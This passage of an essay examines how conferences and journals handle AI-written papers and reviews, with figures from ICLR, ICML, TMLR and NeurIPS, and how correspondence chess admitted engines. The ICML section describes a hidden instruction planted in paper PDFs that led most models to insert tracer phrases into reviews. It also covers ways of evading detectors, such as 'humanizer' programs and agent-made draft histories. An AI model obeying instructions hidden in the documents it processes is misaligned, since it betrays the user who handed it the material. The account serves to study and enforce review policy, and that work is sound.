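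Output per author is better evidence, because a growing field mainly adds authors, while a writing tool lets each author produce more. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports a sharp rise in monthly submissions per author at open repositories, where researchers post papers that anyone can read. Submissions to arXiv, the best known of these, roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in only two years, to 40,363. Submissions to TMLR (Transactions on Machine Learning Research), a journal that accepts papers all year round, tripled in a year, according to Sina Finance's *AI代写论文露馅？顶刊主编一问，作者啥都答不上来* (2026). Single-author papers rose thirteenfold, so their share of the total more than quadrupled.

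ICLR's 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews in 2026, or about four each. At the same number of reviews per paper, the 2027 total would require about 218,000 reviews, or twelve for each of those reviewers. (The fact sheet counts 21,674 reviewers, which would make it ten.)

More submissions also bring in more authors who can review, but not nearly enough of them. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for conferences on language technology, reported in *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) that submissions rose 62 per cent, from 10,518 in January to 17,087 in May. The number of reviewers rose by only 23 per cent, from 8,633 to 10,636.

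### ICLR's limits for 2027

For 2027, ICLR limits each person to being an author on 20 submissions. It also allows each person only one submission on which no author is qualified to review. To qualify, a researcher needs an accepted paper at one of about 25 listed conferences and journals. If people are still over a limit at the deadline, ICLR rejects excess papers at random until everyone is within the limits. As in earlier years, it publishes the authors' names after review, even on rejected papers.

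ICLR's chairs explained that a fast-growing field has more newcomers than experts, and that AI can now generate "paper-shaped objects" for people who cannot check the claims in them. In 2026, about 20 per cent of submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these. (That would be nearly 1,000 papers, more than the 779 desk rejections in its official retrospective, so the two counts must be based on different definitions.) Reviewers accepted the rest about half as often as papers by committee members. But even half of ICLR's overall acceptance rate would be nearly 14 per cent, and a paper that takes ten hours to write is worth submitting at a much lower rate than that.

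The one-paper rule would have removed few papers in 2026. About 40 per cent of the papers without a qualified reviewer, or 8 per cent of all submissions, came from authors who had submitted several such papers, and the rule would still have let each of those authors keep one.

The 20-paper limit affects even fewer people, since under 0.2 per cent of authors exceeded it in 2026 and none had more than 20 papers accepted. The chairs said that 20 was not a reasonable number of papers for one person. They avoided setting a lower limit at short notice because junior researchers can't always control which papers their supervisor joins, and might lose their own submissions as a result.

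A limit on submissions works by making authors choose which papers to send. Someone with one good paper and nine poor ones will send the good one if the limit is one, but will send all ten if the limit is twenty.

Publishing names with rejected papers also puts reputations at risk. Suppose a public rejection harms an author as much as losing 50 hours of work. A ten-hour paper is then worth submitting only if 1,000p is greater than 10 + 50(1 − p), which requires an acceptance chance of about 5.7 per cent instead of 1 per cent. But a newcomer may have little reputation to lose, and ICLR had this policy throughout the recent growth in submissions, so it can't be a strong deterrent alone.

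The chairs conceded that the new rules would hurt some good researchers, such as those who had published only in other fields and junior researchers with a backlog of papers that earlier conferences had reviewed badly. They also acknowledged that the rules encouraged gift authorship, in which a qualified researcher is listed as an author without contributing to the paper. One such researcher could exempt up to 20 papers from the one-paper rule. The chairs said they were looking for gift authorship and asked people to report it.

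Random rejection also removes more papers than necessary. Suppose two researchers each have 21 papers, including one they wrote together. Rejecting the joint paper would bring both within the limit of 20, but a random draw will almost certainly reject two papers. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) proposes using optimisation to choose which papers to reject. Its tests on 11 years of ICLR data suggest that this could avoid up to 19 per cent of unnecessary desk rejections.

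Hiemstra would go much further and have conferences invite their speakers, which he thinks could also give more places to women and to researchers from low-income countries. The rest of the papers could go online. Inviting speakers would remove the reviewing load, but organisers tend to invite people they have heard of. An unknown student with an excellent paper has a better chance under peer review, even with a one-paper limit.

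If the reported total is right, submissions nearly tripled despite the limits, though nobody knows how many there would have been without them.

### Making authors supply reviewers

Conferences can also ask authors to contribute as much reviewing time as their papers use. At ICLR, anyone with three or more papers must review at least six, and each paper with a qualified author must have one who reviews at least three. These requirements don't supply enough reviews, because each paper needs about four and the same researcher can be the required reviewer for several papers. Someone with 20 submissions can meet both requirements by reviewing six papers, though those submissions need about 78 reviews.

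ACL Rolling Review has been stricter. Its *Announcement for authors and reviewers submitting to January ARR* (2025) required all authors to register as reviewers or area chairs or face desk rejection. After the surge in May, it went further with its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), which took effect in October. Each paper must now name a qualified person who will review and who vouches that the work is ready for a leading conference. That person can support only two papers and writes at most ten reviews, so each paper brings up to five reviews. Papers without such a person enter a lottery for any reviewing capacity left over. Nobody may submit more than 20 papers, or more than five as first author.

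The data behind the policy also cast doubt on ICLR's one-paper rule. ACL Rolling Review said its data suggested that it could not allow newcomers one free submission. About 38 per cent of papers in the May cycle came from authors who had contributed no reviewing, and most of those authors had submitted only one paper, so a one-paper limit would not have removed most of that reviewing load.

The lottery protects reviewers, but it gives an excellent first paper the same chance of review as a worthless one. It may discourage some weak papers by lowering their chance of acceptance. If only a third of the papers in the lottery get reviews, a paper that takes ten hours to write is worth the time only if reviewers would have a 3 per cent chance of accepting it, instead of 1 per cent without the lottery.

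### Yearly budgets at TMLR

Under a fixed limit, each paper counts the same for a solo author as for a member of a large team. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, argues in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (2026) that this is unfair to teams, and that a senior researcher who reaches the limit can block junior colleagues from submitting.

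The obvious alternative is to divide the cost equally, so that each author of a five-person paper pays a fifth. But an author could then add four names to every paper and submit five times as many. Shah's harmonic rule lowers the cost more slowly. In its simplest form, a paper with a authors costs each of them:

1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/a)

For two authors this is 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. With a budget of 2 a year, an author whose papers all have the same number of authors could submit:

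| Authors on each paper | Fixed limit | Harmonic rule | Equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 9 | 2 | 5 | 18 |

Shah took the formula from a model of authorship credit that Hodge and Greenberg proposed and Hagen later checked against survey data. In that model, the lead author of a five-person paper gets about 44 per cent of the credit, and under the harmonic rule the paper also uses 0.44 of the budget. Adding names lets a lead author submit more papers, but the total credit never exceeds that of two solo papers.

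TMLR announced yearly submission limits in June 2026. People who write alone may submit two papers a year, while people whose papers all have nine authors may submit nine. Active reviewers and editors get double. The basic rule would allow only five papers in the nine-author case, so TMLR must be using a more generous version. Shah warns that such versions weaken the protection against padding. Under the same credit model, a lead author who added eight names to every paper could get credit equal to 3.2 solo papers instead of 2. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for treating large teams better, since finding eight willing people takes effort.

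### Fees, early rejection and limits elsewhere

Some journals, particularly in economics, charge a submission fee. To replace the lost effort and raise the threshold from 1 per cent back to 30, a fee would have to be worth 290 hours of work, or $8,700 to someone whose time is worth $30 an hour. A $100 fee would raise it only to about 1.3 per cent. That fee would do more to deter somebody who generates fifty papers at an hour each and hopes one gets through, because submitting them all would cost $5,000. It could also shut out a student in a poor country.

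AAAI, another large AI conference, reviews papers in two stages, which ICLR's chairs mention as a useful experiment. Papers that do badly in the first stage don't go on to the second. If every paper gets two reviews and only half get two more, the average is three reviews per paper instead of four. This saves a quarter of the reviewing, but weak papers are still as easy to submit as before.

ICML, a conference similar in size to ICLR, had over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers in 2026 (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). To target authors who split one idea into many papers, the organisers now treat an author's other submissions as prior work, so each paper has to be new compared with the rest.

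Moderators at arXiv used to restrict only people who submitted far more than anyone could plausibly write. Boboris explains that AI has made it unclear how much that is. On 1 October 2026 arXiv therefore began limiting everyone while it works out a better rule. The limit is two papers a month, according to Lemire (2026), in *Research paper overload*, and Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*. Few careful researchers write 24 papers a year, so the limit should mostly affect people who rely heavily on AI or put their names on very many projects.

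Social science journals have also limited submissions. The political science journal AJPS (2026) announced a limit in November, observing that AI has made it easier to review literature, collect data and design statistical models. The public administration journal JPART allows an author three submissions a year, but no third if it desk-rejects the first two. This gives authors a reason to hold back a poor paper, because submitting it may use up a slot they could have used for a better one.

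### Placeholder results

A person who ran an experiment and typed the results into a table knew whether the numbers were real. In October 2026, *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) listed 20 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 that contained unfinished or invented material, often labeled as such. One contained "simulated placeholder results" with a note that they should be replaced with actual ones. About half of the 20 had numbers labeled in the papers as hypothetical, provisional or something similar. Most of the others had gaps or results still marked "TBD" (to be determined), in one case in the abstract.

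Shah found more than a dozen similar papers on arXiv. One reported success rates of 100 and 90.6 per cent in its abstract, but according to the caption of the table with those figures, they were part of a planning scenario and had not been measured.

Shah found the papers with an automated search, then checked them by hand and left out many ambiguous ones. He cautioned that the statements don't establish whether the experiments took place, whether AI was involved or whether anyone meant to mislead. Leftover instructions are what one would expect if a language model wrote the text and nobody read it, but a hurried author could also have forgotten to fill in a table.

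Twenty papers out of 55,972 would be about one in 2,800. This is a minimum, because the search could find only papers that still contained the admission. A paper whose author deleted the caption but kept the invented numbers would not be on the list.

### Asking authors about their papers

In August 2026 Shah tested whether authors understood what they had submitted to TMLR. He picked ten papers heading for desk rejection and invited their authors to discuss them. Sina Finance reports that one author withdrew, one was too busy and one missed the meeting. Of the seven who came, only one answered every question, and that author had made a major error in one of the main results. Three could describe the general idea but struggled with the technical details. The other three, all sole authors, could not answer basic questions about their own papers.

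These papers were already close to rejection, so they reveal little about the average submission. They do suggest that TMLR's editors were rejecting the right papers, which matters because the journal's desk rejections had risen from about 6 per cent of submissions in 2023 to 53 per cent. But Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers, or about three hours each, and no journal could do that for thousands of submissions.

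From January 2027, TMLR will require some authors to complete an automated interview before their papers receive full review, according to its *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026). The journal will also expect more ambitious work, and will treat research that anyone could produce with a few generic prompts as a class project. This should make papers that now take little effort to write less likely to be accepted.

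The interview program, greCAPTCHA, writes questions about a paper, such as why the authors made a choice that the text doesn't explain or when their method would fail. Its developers, who include Shah, tested it on 31 researchers. Each answered questions about their own paper and an unfamiliar one. The program's scores ranked a person's own paper above an unfamiliar one about 90 per cent of the time. One participant had an AI model explain all of the unfamiliar paper beforehand but scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own.

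The lowest error rate the developers reported was about 20 per cent. Suppose TMLR interviews 1,000 authors, 300 of whom don't understand their work, and the program errs equally often with both groups. It would flag 240 of those 300 but also 140 of the other 700, so more than a third of the flagged authors would understand their work. Some of them might have failed because a co-author wrote the part they were asked about, or because they type slowly or speak little English. TMLR could reduce that share by interviewing only authors whose papers already look doubtful, and an editor could talk to anyone who fails before rejecting the paper.

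## Academic rules on AI-written papers and reviews

TMLR's interviews let an editor question the authors, but most conferences can examine only the text. Many still restrict how people produce that text. Some forbid reviewers to use language models at all, while others let a model correct a reviewer's grammar but not supply the opinions. Conferences hardly needed such rules when only a person who had read a paper could write a plausible review of it, but now a review can look the same whether or not a machine produced it.

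### A ban and a limited permission at ICML

ICML banned reviewers from using language models in 2025. In 2026 it kept a complete ban for some reviewers and let others use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own wording. The second group still could not use one to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or draft the review. Authors could insist on the complete ban, and did so for 29 per cent of papers.

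Dudík and colleagues, several of whom ran the conference, used this arrangement for a randomised experiment. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, they randomly assigned a tenth to reviewers under the ban. ICML accepted 27.0 per cent of these papers and 26.5 per cent of the rest. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, respectively.

The team also randomly divided about 1,900 reviewers who were happy with either policy, then compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers. Average scores differed by only 0.002 points. Reviewers allowed to use AI wrote about 5.5 per cent more, but area chairs rated the two groups' reviews about equally.

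The choice of rule therefore mattered little to authors. The comparison is weaker evidence about how language models affect scores, because many reviewers ignored their rule. It could have missed a difference of about 0.07 points between the groups. If the ban stopped only 13 in 100 reviewers from using a model, as a detector's results suggest, using one could have changed those reviewers' scores by half a point on average without the comparison detecting it. If the ban stopped 69 in 100, as reviewers' own answers suggest, the undetected change could be only about a tenth of a point.

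Those answers come from an anonymous survey that the team ran in July, after the review process had ended. It drew 1,486 replies from reviewers and area chairs. Of the reviewers under the ban, 22.5 per cent said they had used a model anyway. Of those with limited permission, 36.5 per cent reported at least one forbidden use, such as asking for ideas for feedback or drafting part of the review. Many blamed their workload or said they weren't sure what was allowed. About 41 per cent of reviewers with limited permission had asked a model to check a paper's technical correctness, which the policy neither allowed nor forbade.

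### Two hidden phrases

ICML did not use an ordinary detector to enforce the ban. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe how the chairs marked the papers instead:

1. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they drew two of the phrases at random.
3. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF file, telling any language model that read it to include both phrases in its review. A person reading the paper would not see the instruction.
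4. If a reviewer gave the file to a model and pasted in the answer, the phrases usually came with it. In tests, most models obeyed more than 80 per cent of the time.
5. Software searched the reviews for the phrases. A person then checked every match, in case the reviewer had merely noticed the instruction and mentioned it.

The dictionary yields more than 14 billion possible pairs, but an honest reviewer might still use the two phrases drawn for a paper by coincidence. If a review contains eight phrases from the dictionary, it contains 28 pairs, and the chance that one of them is the pair drawn for that paper is about 1 in 516 million. Across the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, the chance of even one false match would be about 1 in 10,000, the same figure the chairs calculated.

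*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) proposes the method and explains why organisers should draw the phrases at random. A detector that judges style may keep accusing the same honest person because their writing happens to resemble a model's, but a random phrase has no connection with anyone's style. There also have to be enough possible phrases to keep false matches rare. One mark the team tried was an opening phrase assembled from short lists, with 1,200 possible combinations. Used alone on 53,000 reviews, it could produce as many as 44 false matches.

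ICML's marks exposed 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1 per cent of the conference's reviews. The chairs deleted these reviews. They also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because the marks had appeared in more than half of their reviews.

The heavier penalty was the rejection of the reviewers' own papers. Every ICML submission has to name a qualified author who will review other people's work. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 had been named this way, and the chairs desk-rejected the 497 papers that named them. ICML had warned that reviewers who failed in their duties could lose all their submissions.

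It's easy to see why the chairs chose this penalty, because a conference has few other ways to punish an unpaid volunteer. But it also punished the reviewers' co-authors, who may have known nothing about the breach and could hardly have prevented it, since reviewing is confidential.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Three ways of measuring how many people broke ICML's ban gave very different results:

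| Method | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks | Reviews containing both phrases | 1.5% of about 53,000 reviews |
| Anonymous survey | Reviewers who admit any use of a model | 22.5% of 732 reviewers |
| Pangram, a commercial detector | Reviews not classed as fully human-written | About 48% of a sample of reviews |

The marks catch only people who upload the file and paste in the answer without removing the phrases. A reviewer who asked a model to explain a theorem or tidy a paragraph broke the ban without leaving a mark. The survey counts all such uses.

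The marks exposed 506 reviewers, between 4 and 5 per cent of the roughly 11,000 under the ban, and Dudík and colleagues excluded them from the survey. The 22.5 per cent therefore includes only rule-breakers whom the marks missed. If the survey was representative, the marks caught fewer than one in five of those who broke the ban.

The true share is probably higher than 22.5 per cent. Only about 7 per cent of ICML's reviewers answered, and those who had broken the rule had a reason to stay silent. Pangram's result also suggests a higher share, although the detector makes mistakes.

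The ban had some effect. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, Pangram classed 48 per cent of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35 per cent of reviews where AI was allowed. But the marks will probably catch fewer people next time. Agarwal and colleagues admit that the marks were easy to get round and that the public knew about them for almost the whole review period. Some survey respondents called the method "already obsolete" because newer models can avoid the trap too.

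### Detectors and polished reviews

A detector needs no hidden instruction, so an organiser can use it on any text. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on about 50,000 reviews in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They started with human reviews from 2017 or earlier, before language models could have helped, then had models polish these reviews or write new ones of the same papers.

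The two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, recognised 98.3 and 95.8 per cent of the fully AI-written reviews. Pangram flagged none of the unaided human reviews and GPTZero flagged 1 per cent. But Pangram classed 3.1 per cent of the human reviews polished by a model as AI-written, and GPTZero classed 3.4 per cent that way. NeurIPS had over 75,000 reviews in 2025. If every reviewer at a conference that size used a model only for polishing, these error rates could produce more than 2,000 false accusations.

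A complete ban avoids this mistake because it prohibits polishing too. A ban is hard to enforce fully, since Pangram classed three quarters of the polished reviews as human, but it is easier to enforce than a rule that allows polishing. However, most of ICML's survey respondents thought polishing should be allowed.

Reviewers can also break a polishing-only rule by accident. Saha and colleagues found that models sometimes added new points to a review when the user attached the paper, set a generous word limit or forgot to ask for the content to stay the same. Trying to avoid suspicion can also increase it. Running polished reviews through a "humanizer", a program meant to disguise AI writing, raised the share that GPTZero classed as AI-written from 3 to 66 per cent.

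In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) audited four AI-text detectors. According to Chicago Booth, they suggest that an organisation first decide how much human writing it will accept being wrongly flagged, perhaps 0.5 per cent, and then compare detectors at that level. This is sensible, but a limit based on unaided writing would not protect people who use a model in a way the rules allow.

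### Position papers at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, another of the largest machine learning conferences, has a track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field. For 2026, its chairs required people to write these papers themselves, use AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes", and declare how they had used it.

NeurIPS then ran Pangram, an AI-text detector, on the submissions. Pangram splits a paper into passages and estimates the probability that each contains AI-written text. A paper's score is the share of its passages with a probability above 75 per cent. With passages of 250 to 350 words, 28 per cent of the papers scored 100 per cent.

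The chairs worried that a few AI-written sentences could cause Pangram to flag a long passage, so they repeated the test with passages of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90 per cent fell from 42.7 to 12.7 per cent. They checked the detector in several ways:

- None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT existed, scored even 50 per cent with the longer passages.
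- Ten papers written by ChatGPT all scored at least 70 per cent with the shorter passages, and seven scored at least 90 per cent.
- The chairs took one short extract from each of ten older papers and had a model edit or rewrite it in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits, but it did flag the clearly forbidden ones.

They then combined the scores with other evidence:

| Score | Further grounds | Papers | Decision |
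|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Desk rejection |
| 80% or more | An author had another desk rejection, or had submitted several papers alone with at least one scoring this high | 79 | Desk rejection |
| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or did not declare it | 22 | Desk rejection |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Proof of human work required |

The chairs marked 178 papers, or 18.4 per cent of submissions, for desk rejection, normally without appeal. They asked authors for proof on another 12.7 per cent.

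The 159 older papers show that Pangram seldom flags a whole paper written without AI. But the policy allowed copy-editing with AI, and the chairs tested Pangram on only ten extracts edited that way. It made no errors on them, which is consistent with a true error rate as high as 26 per cent.

Saha and colleagues argue that their 3 per cent error rate doesn't necessarily undermine the rejections, because it applies to single passages. If a polished paper has 50 passages and each has a 3 per cent chance of a false flag, one or two false flags would be normal, while a score of 80 per cent would require 40 flags. But this assumes the errors are independent, and they may not be, because a person's writing style runs through the whole paper.

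The same problem affects the 79 papers that the chairs rejected partly because of the authors' other submissions. If Pangram misjudged an author's style, it could easily do so in two papers, and each rejection would seem to support the other.

Authors who had to supply proof needed a version history of their paper that identified a draft from before they used AI, a draft from just after the main AI edits, and the final version. They then had to show that the AI had added nothing of substance and that a person had checked its work. The chairs said they might accept equivalent evidence. NeurIPS announced this on 2 June and set a deadline of 15 June, so an honest author who had not kept old drafts would have had difficulty supplying proof. NeurIPS does not appear to have published the results of these appeals.

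The chairs defended putting the burden on authors by arguing that nobody can tell from the text whether an author used AI carefully, and that reviewers should not have to investigate. This is a reasonable argument for requiring authors to keep records, but it would have been fairer to tell them about the requirement before they wrote their papers.

### Invented references at ICLR

ICLR had faced similar suspicions in November 2025. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports an estimate by Pangram's makers that 21 per cent of ICLR's reviews were fully AI-generated. Saha and colleagues think this may be too high, because Pangram usually also labels reviews as fully AI-generated when a model has expanded a person's own points.

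ICLR's policy allowed people to use language models but required them to disclose that use and take responsibility for the result. In response to the suspicions, ICLR said it would use detectors to choose papers for closer inspection, but would act only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence of a problem, such as a false claim or a reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

Language models sometimes invent references. ICLR used software to extract the references from each submission and look them up in bibliographic databases and on the web. The software made many mistakes, for example when authors had translated the title of a foreign paper into English. An area chair and then the programme chairs therefore checked each flagged paper, so at least three people saw it. ICLR desk-rejected the papers confirmed to contain invented references and let the authors appeal.

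ICLR treated reviews more leniently than papers. It ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which ones both detectors had classed as entirely AI-written. Area chairs could consider this when reporting poor reviews. ICLR said it would drop reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor reviews, but it didn't want to punish those who had made sound judgements and used a model to help with the writing.

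ICLR could enforce its rule on references because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists without knowing who wrote the citation. Evasion is also less of a problem than at ICML, where a reviewer can delete the hidden phrases and still submit a machine-written review. An author trying to avoid rejection from ICLR can run a similar program before submitting and replace the invented references with real ones, which is roughly what ICLR wants. But correct references don't make a paper's other claims true, so this rule covers only a small part of what can go wrong.

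### Judging the text or its origin

In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, the journal editor and peer reviewer Munger (2026) describes receiving three papers in two months that seemed largely AI-written. All three journals required authors to disclose AI use, but the disclosures were missing or incomplete. The editors declined to do more than let Munger raise the matter in a critical review.

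A journal that rejects such papers for being bad doesn't have to prove how they were written. It also doesn't reward dishonesty. Under a rule against AI writing, an author who admits to using a model risks rejection and might avoid it by lying. NeurIPS reduced this problem by treating undeclared use more harshly than declared use. Some respondents to ICML's survey similarly objected that unenforceable restrictions on reviewers "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors".

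Reviewers have to read a paper to discover that it's bad, and their time is already scarce. In *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, Hullman and Siddiq (2026) invite reviewers to decline papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated. They argue that peer review assumes authors chose their claims deliberately and are prepared to defend them, which is less certain when a model has written the text. They consider AI prose an imperfect sign of neglect, and they want journals and conferences to find better ways to establish that authors stand behind their work.

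Reviewers are also poor judges of quality. Dudík and colleagues cite an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned an error planted in a paper. In another, people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded with useless text. A confident, fluent paper or review can therefore do well even if it's wrong.

The argument that origin matters is stronger for reviews than for papers. A correct proof is just as useful if a machine wrote it, but reviewers who all consult the same model may supply only one independent opinion between them. An area chair who judges the reviews one at a time won't notice, because each may look fine on its own.

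It still seems better to punish people for poor work than for submitting AI-written work, because they can see the alleged fault and respond to it. It is more reasonable for volunteer reviewers to consider whether AI wrote a paper when they decide what to read. But if most reviewers decline papers that look AI-written, an author they wrongly suspect could have trouble getting a review and have nobody to appeal to.

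An organiser who wants to enforce a rule about whether a person or an AI wrote a paper needs evidence from outside the finished text. Version histories can provide some, but an AI agent could write a paper in stages and produce a convincing set of drafts. TMLR's automated interviews have a similar weakness, since an agent could type the answers unless somebody watches the author.

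## Admitting AI openly under separate or changed rules

An organiser who can't tell whether a person or a machine did the work can also allow machines, as correspondence chess has done. Its players are at home and have days to think about each move, so no arbiter could keep them from using an engine. The current rules of the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), which runs the world championship, require every rated event to allow computers (ICCF, 2026). The federation therefore doesn't need z-scores, searches or cameras to catch engine users.

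### Draws in correspondence chess

Before engines were strong, the best correspondence players won often. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, in the 1960s, by three points. Most games are now drawn. *Correspondence Chess* (Nickel, 2015), an open letter to the ICCF, gives figures for three finals. Figures for later finals come from a forum post, *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, and two official reports, both titled *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025, 2026).

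| Final | Began | Games finished | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26th | 2010 | 135 | 81.5% |
| 27th | 2011 | 136 | 88.2% |
| 28th (by June 2015) | 2013 | 121 | 90.1% |
| 32nd | 2020 | 136 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022 | 136 | 92.6% |
| 34th (by August 2026) | 2024 | about 57 | 100% |

Even these figures make recent finals look more competitive than they were. In the 32nd final, one player lost 13 of the 17 games that had a winner. Of the 120 games between the other players, 116 were draws. In the 33rd, the only games with a winner were ten losses by a former champion who died during the event. All 120 games between the other players were draws, so the ten winners shared the title.

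Even without engines, more than 70 per cent of games between elite grandmasters end in draws, according to Harvard Gazette's *Breaking chess's rating stalemate* (2026), because strong players make few mistakes. Engines have made nearly everyone in a correspondence final even more accurate than those grandmasters.

### What the players still contribute

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, studied 112 people who played in three kinds of chess tournament between 2000 and 2017. In ordinary tournaments, where they played unaided, 39 per cent of games were draws. The share was 54 per cent when they could consult an engine, and 77 per cent when the engine played alone and the person only chose and adjusted it.

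In the ordinary chess games, a player with a rating about 183 points higher was 22 percentage points more likely to win. When engines were involved, a player's rating barely predicted the result. Some people were consistently better than others at working with engines, but this skill was unrelated or even negatively related to ordinary chess skill. The engine-only results come from only 122 games, and all the data predate today's much stronger engines.

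So for a time, admitting computers replaced one contest with another. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship final, insisted in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023) that people had inspired and directed the winning ideas and computers had only checked them. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he was gloomier about the future. He had won the title with two wins and fourteen draws, and one of the wins was due to a clerical error. In another game he manoeuvred for dozens of moves to make his opponent advance one pawn. He thought he could force it one square further, but this would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, enough for his opponent to claim a draw.

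The new contest may now be disappearing too, at least at the top. The ICCF found only 15 qualified players willing to enter the 34th final, instead of the usual 17, and has postponed the next final to 2027. But entries for the preliminaries rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026.

### New ways to find a winner

The draws also distorted the ratings. Under the old system, a player rated 50 points above an opponent was expected to score 0.57 points per game. A draw is worth 0.5, so the stronger player lost rating points for a result that was almost inevitable. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (Glickman, 2025) describes the replacement, which the ICCF adopted in 2023. For two players of equal strength θ, and ignoring the advantage of moving first, the model makes a draw e^(a + bθ) times as likely as a win for a given player. If b is positive, draws become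 more common as both players get stronger, and a draw between two strong players has less effect on their ratings. The new ratings are fairer, but they still can't distinguish players whose results no longer differ.

Other changes try to create them. The ICCF generally requires more wins than losses for a prize or promotion. It also lets organisers of individual all-play-all events break ties by how well players predict their opponents' moves, a method explained in ICCF's *Prediction Criterion System* (2024):

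1. During a set part of the game, usually moves 11 to 40, each player sends a move together with at least one conditional move, meaning a reply to whatever the player expects next.
2. The player earns a point whenever the opponent goes along with the prediction.
3. If the game is a draw, the player with more points wins the tiebreak for that game. Black wins if the points are equal, as compensation for moving second.

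Marjan Šemrl, who devised the method, hopes it will end the practice of "turning on the engine, walking the dog for a few hours" and sending in the result. In a test tournament, every game finished by June 2024 was a draw, but the predictions did separate the players. It is less clear what the predictions measured. The working group hoped that people would avoid the engine's first choice to surprise each other, but the easiest way to predict an opponent who copies an engine is to run the same engine.

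An alternative is to treat some draws as better than others. In 2015, Nickel suggested giving three quarters of a point to a player who stalemates the opponent or finishes with an extra piece against a bare king. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) announced a 78-game trial of a similar system as a tiebreak. By then, about 98 per cent of games in many tournaments were draws. One reader objected that players would stop sacrificing pieces for an attack, because they would finish with less material if it failed.

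The ICCF has also created a world title in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, and has hosted an event that starts from lopsided openings. One participant, posting in the thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025), was pleased to be in a tournament where most games would not be draws.

The ICCF still needs other rules even though it admits engines. Since 2026 it has explicitly banned anyone from holding several accounts, "whether run manually and/or automatically". A player with two accounts in one tournament could lose on purpose with one of them, and a single arranged win could decide a final in which most games are drawn.

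### Engine championships and labelled bots

Giving engines their own competition preserves the human contest and adds a new one. In Chess.com's Computer Chess Championship, described in The New Atlantis, teams submit their programs and Chess.com runs them on its own servers, so nobody has to work out who chose a move and no team can win by bringing a faster computer.

Engines draw with each other too. The Top Chess Engine Championship therefore starts games from unbalanced openings, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). Each pair of engines plays an opening twice, swapping colours, so neither gets an unfair advantage. An engine that wins with the better side and draws with the worse side has outplayed its opponent.

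Contests between programs have their own kind of cheating. The engine Rybka won the World Computer Chess Championship four times in a row from 2007 to 2010. In 2011 the International Computer Games Association, which ran the event, concluded that Rybka's programmer had copied from two other engines, and stripped it of the titles. The championship was partly a contest between programmers, so the organisers still had to establish who had done the work, but by examining code instead of moves.

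Lichess, a free chess site, lets bots play people from accounts that show the word BOT beside their names. A programmer has to register a new account as a bot before it plays any games and can't undo this later. The bot may use an engine and play anyone who accepts its challenge, but it can't join the pools in which Lichess automatically pairs human players. Engines remain forbidden on ordinary accounts, even in correspondence games.

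Most programmers have no reason to avoid the label. They want opponents for their program, and many people enjoy playing a bot if they know it is one. Suppose hiding would bring an owner an extra gain G, the chance of getting caught is q, and the owner loses F if caught. Hiding pays only if:

(1 − q)G > qF

For somebody testing a program on Lichess, G is close to zero, so even a small risk of losing the account makes the label the better choice. In online poker, G is the money a bot can win from people who would leave the table if they knew they were playing a bot. If G is $1,000 and the site would confiscate $500, hiding pays unless the site catches more than two thirds of bots.

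The benefits of a label also matter. A trading firm that registers its algorithms can keep trading, whereas Perplexity expected Amazon to block its shopping agent if the agent identified itself. A label also doesn't stop people from passing off a chess engine's moves as their own to gain a title, a prize or a higher rating. Lichess still has to detect them, but it no longer has to pursue honest programmers too.

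### A conference for AI authors

Researchers often have a reason to hide how much AI contributed to a paper, because most journals and conferences don't accept AI as an author. Agents4Science, a one-day online conference in October 2025, removed this reason by requiring AI to be the main author. Its organisers, including James Zou of Stanford University, presented it in *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) as a low-risk place to develop rules for such work.

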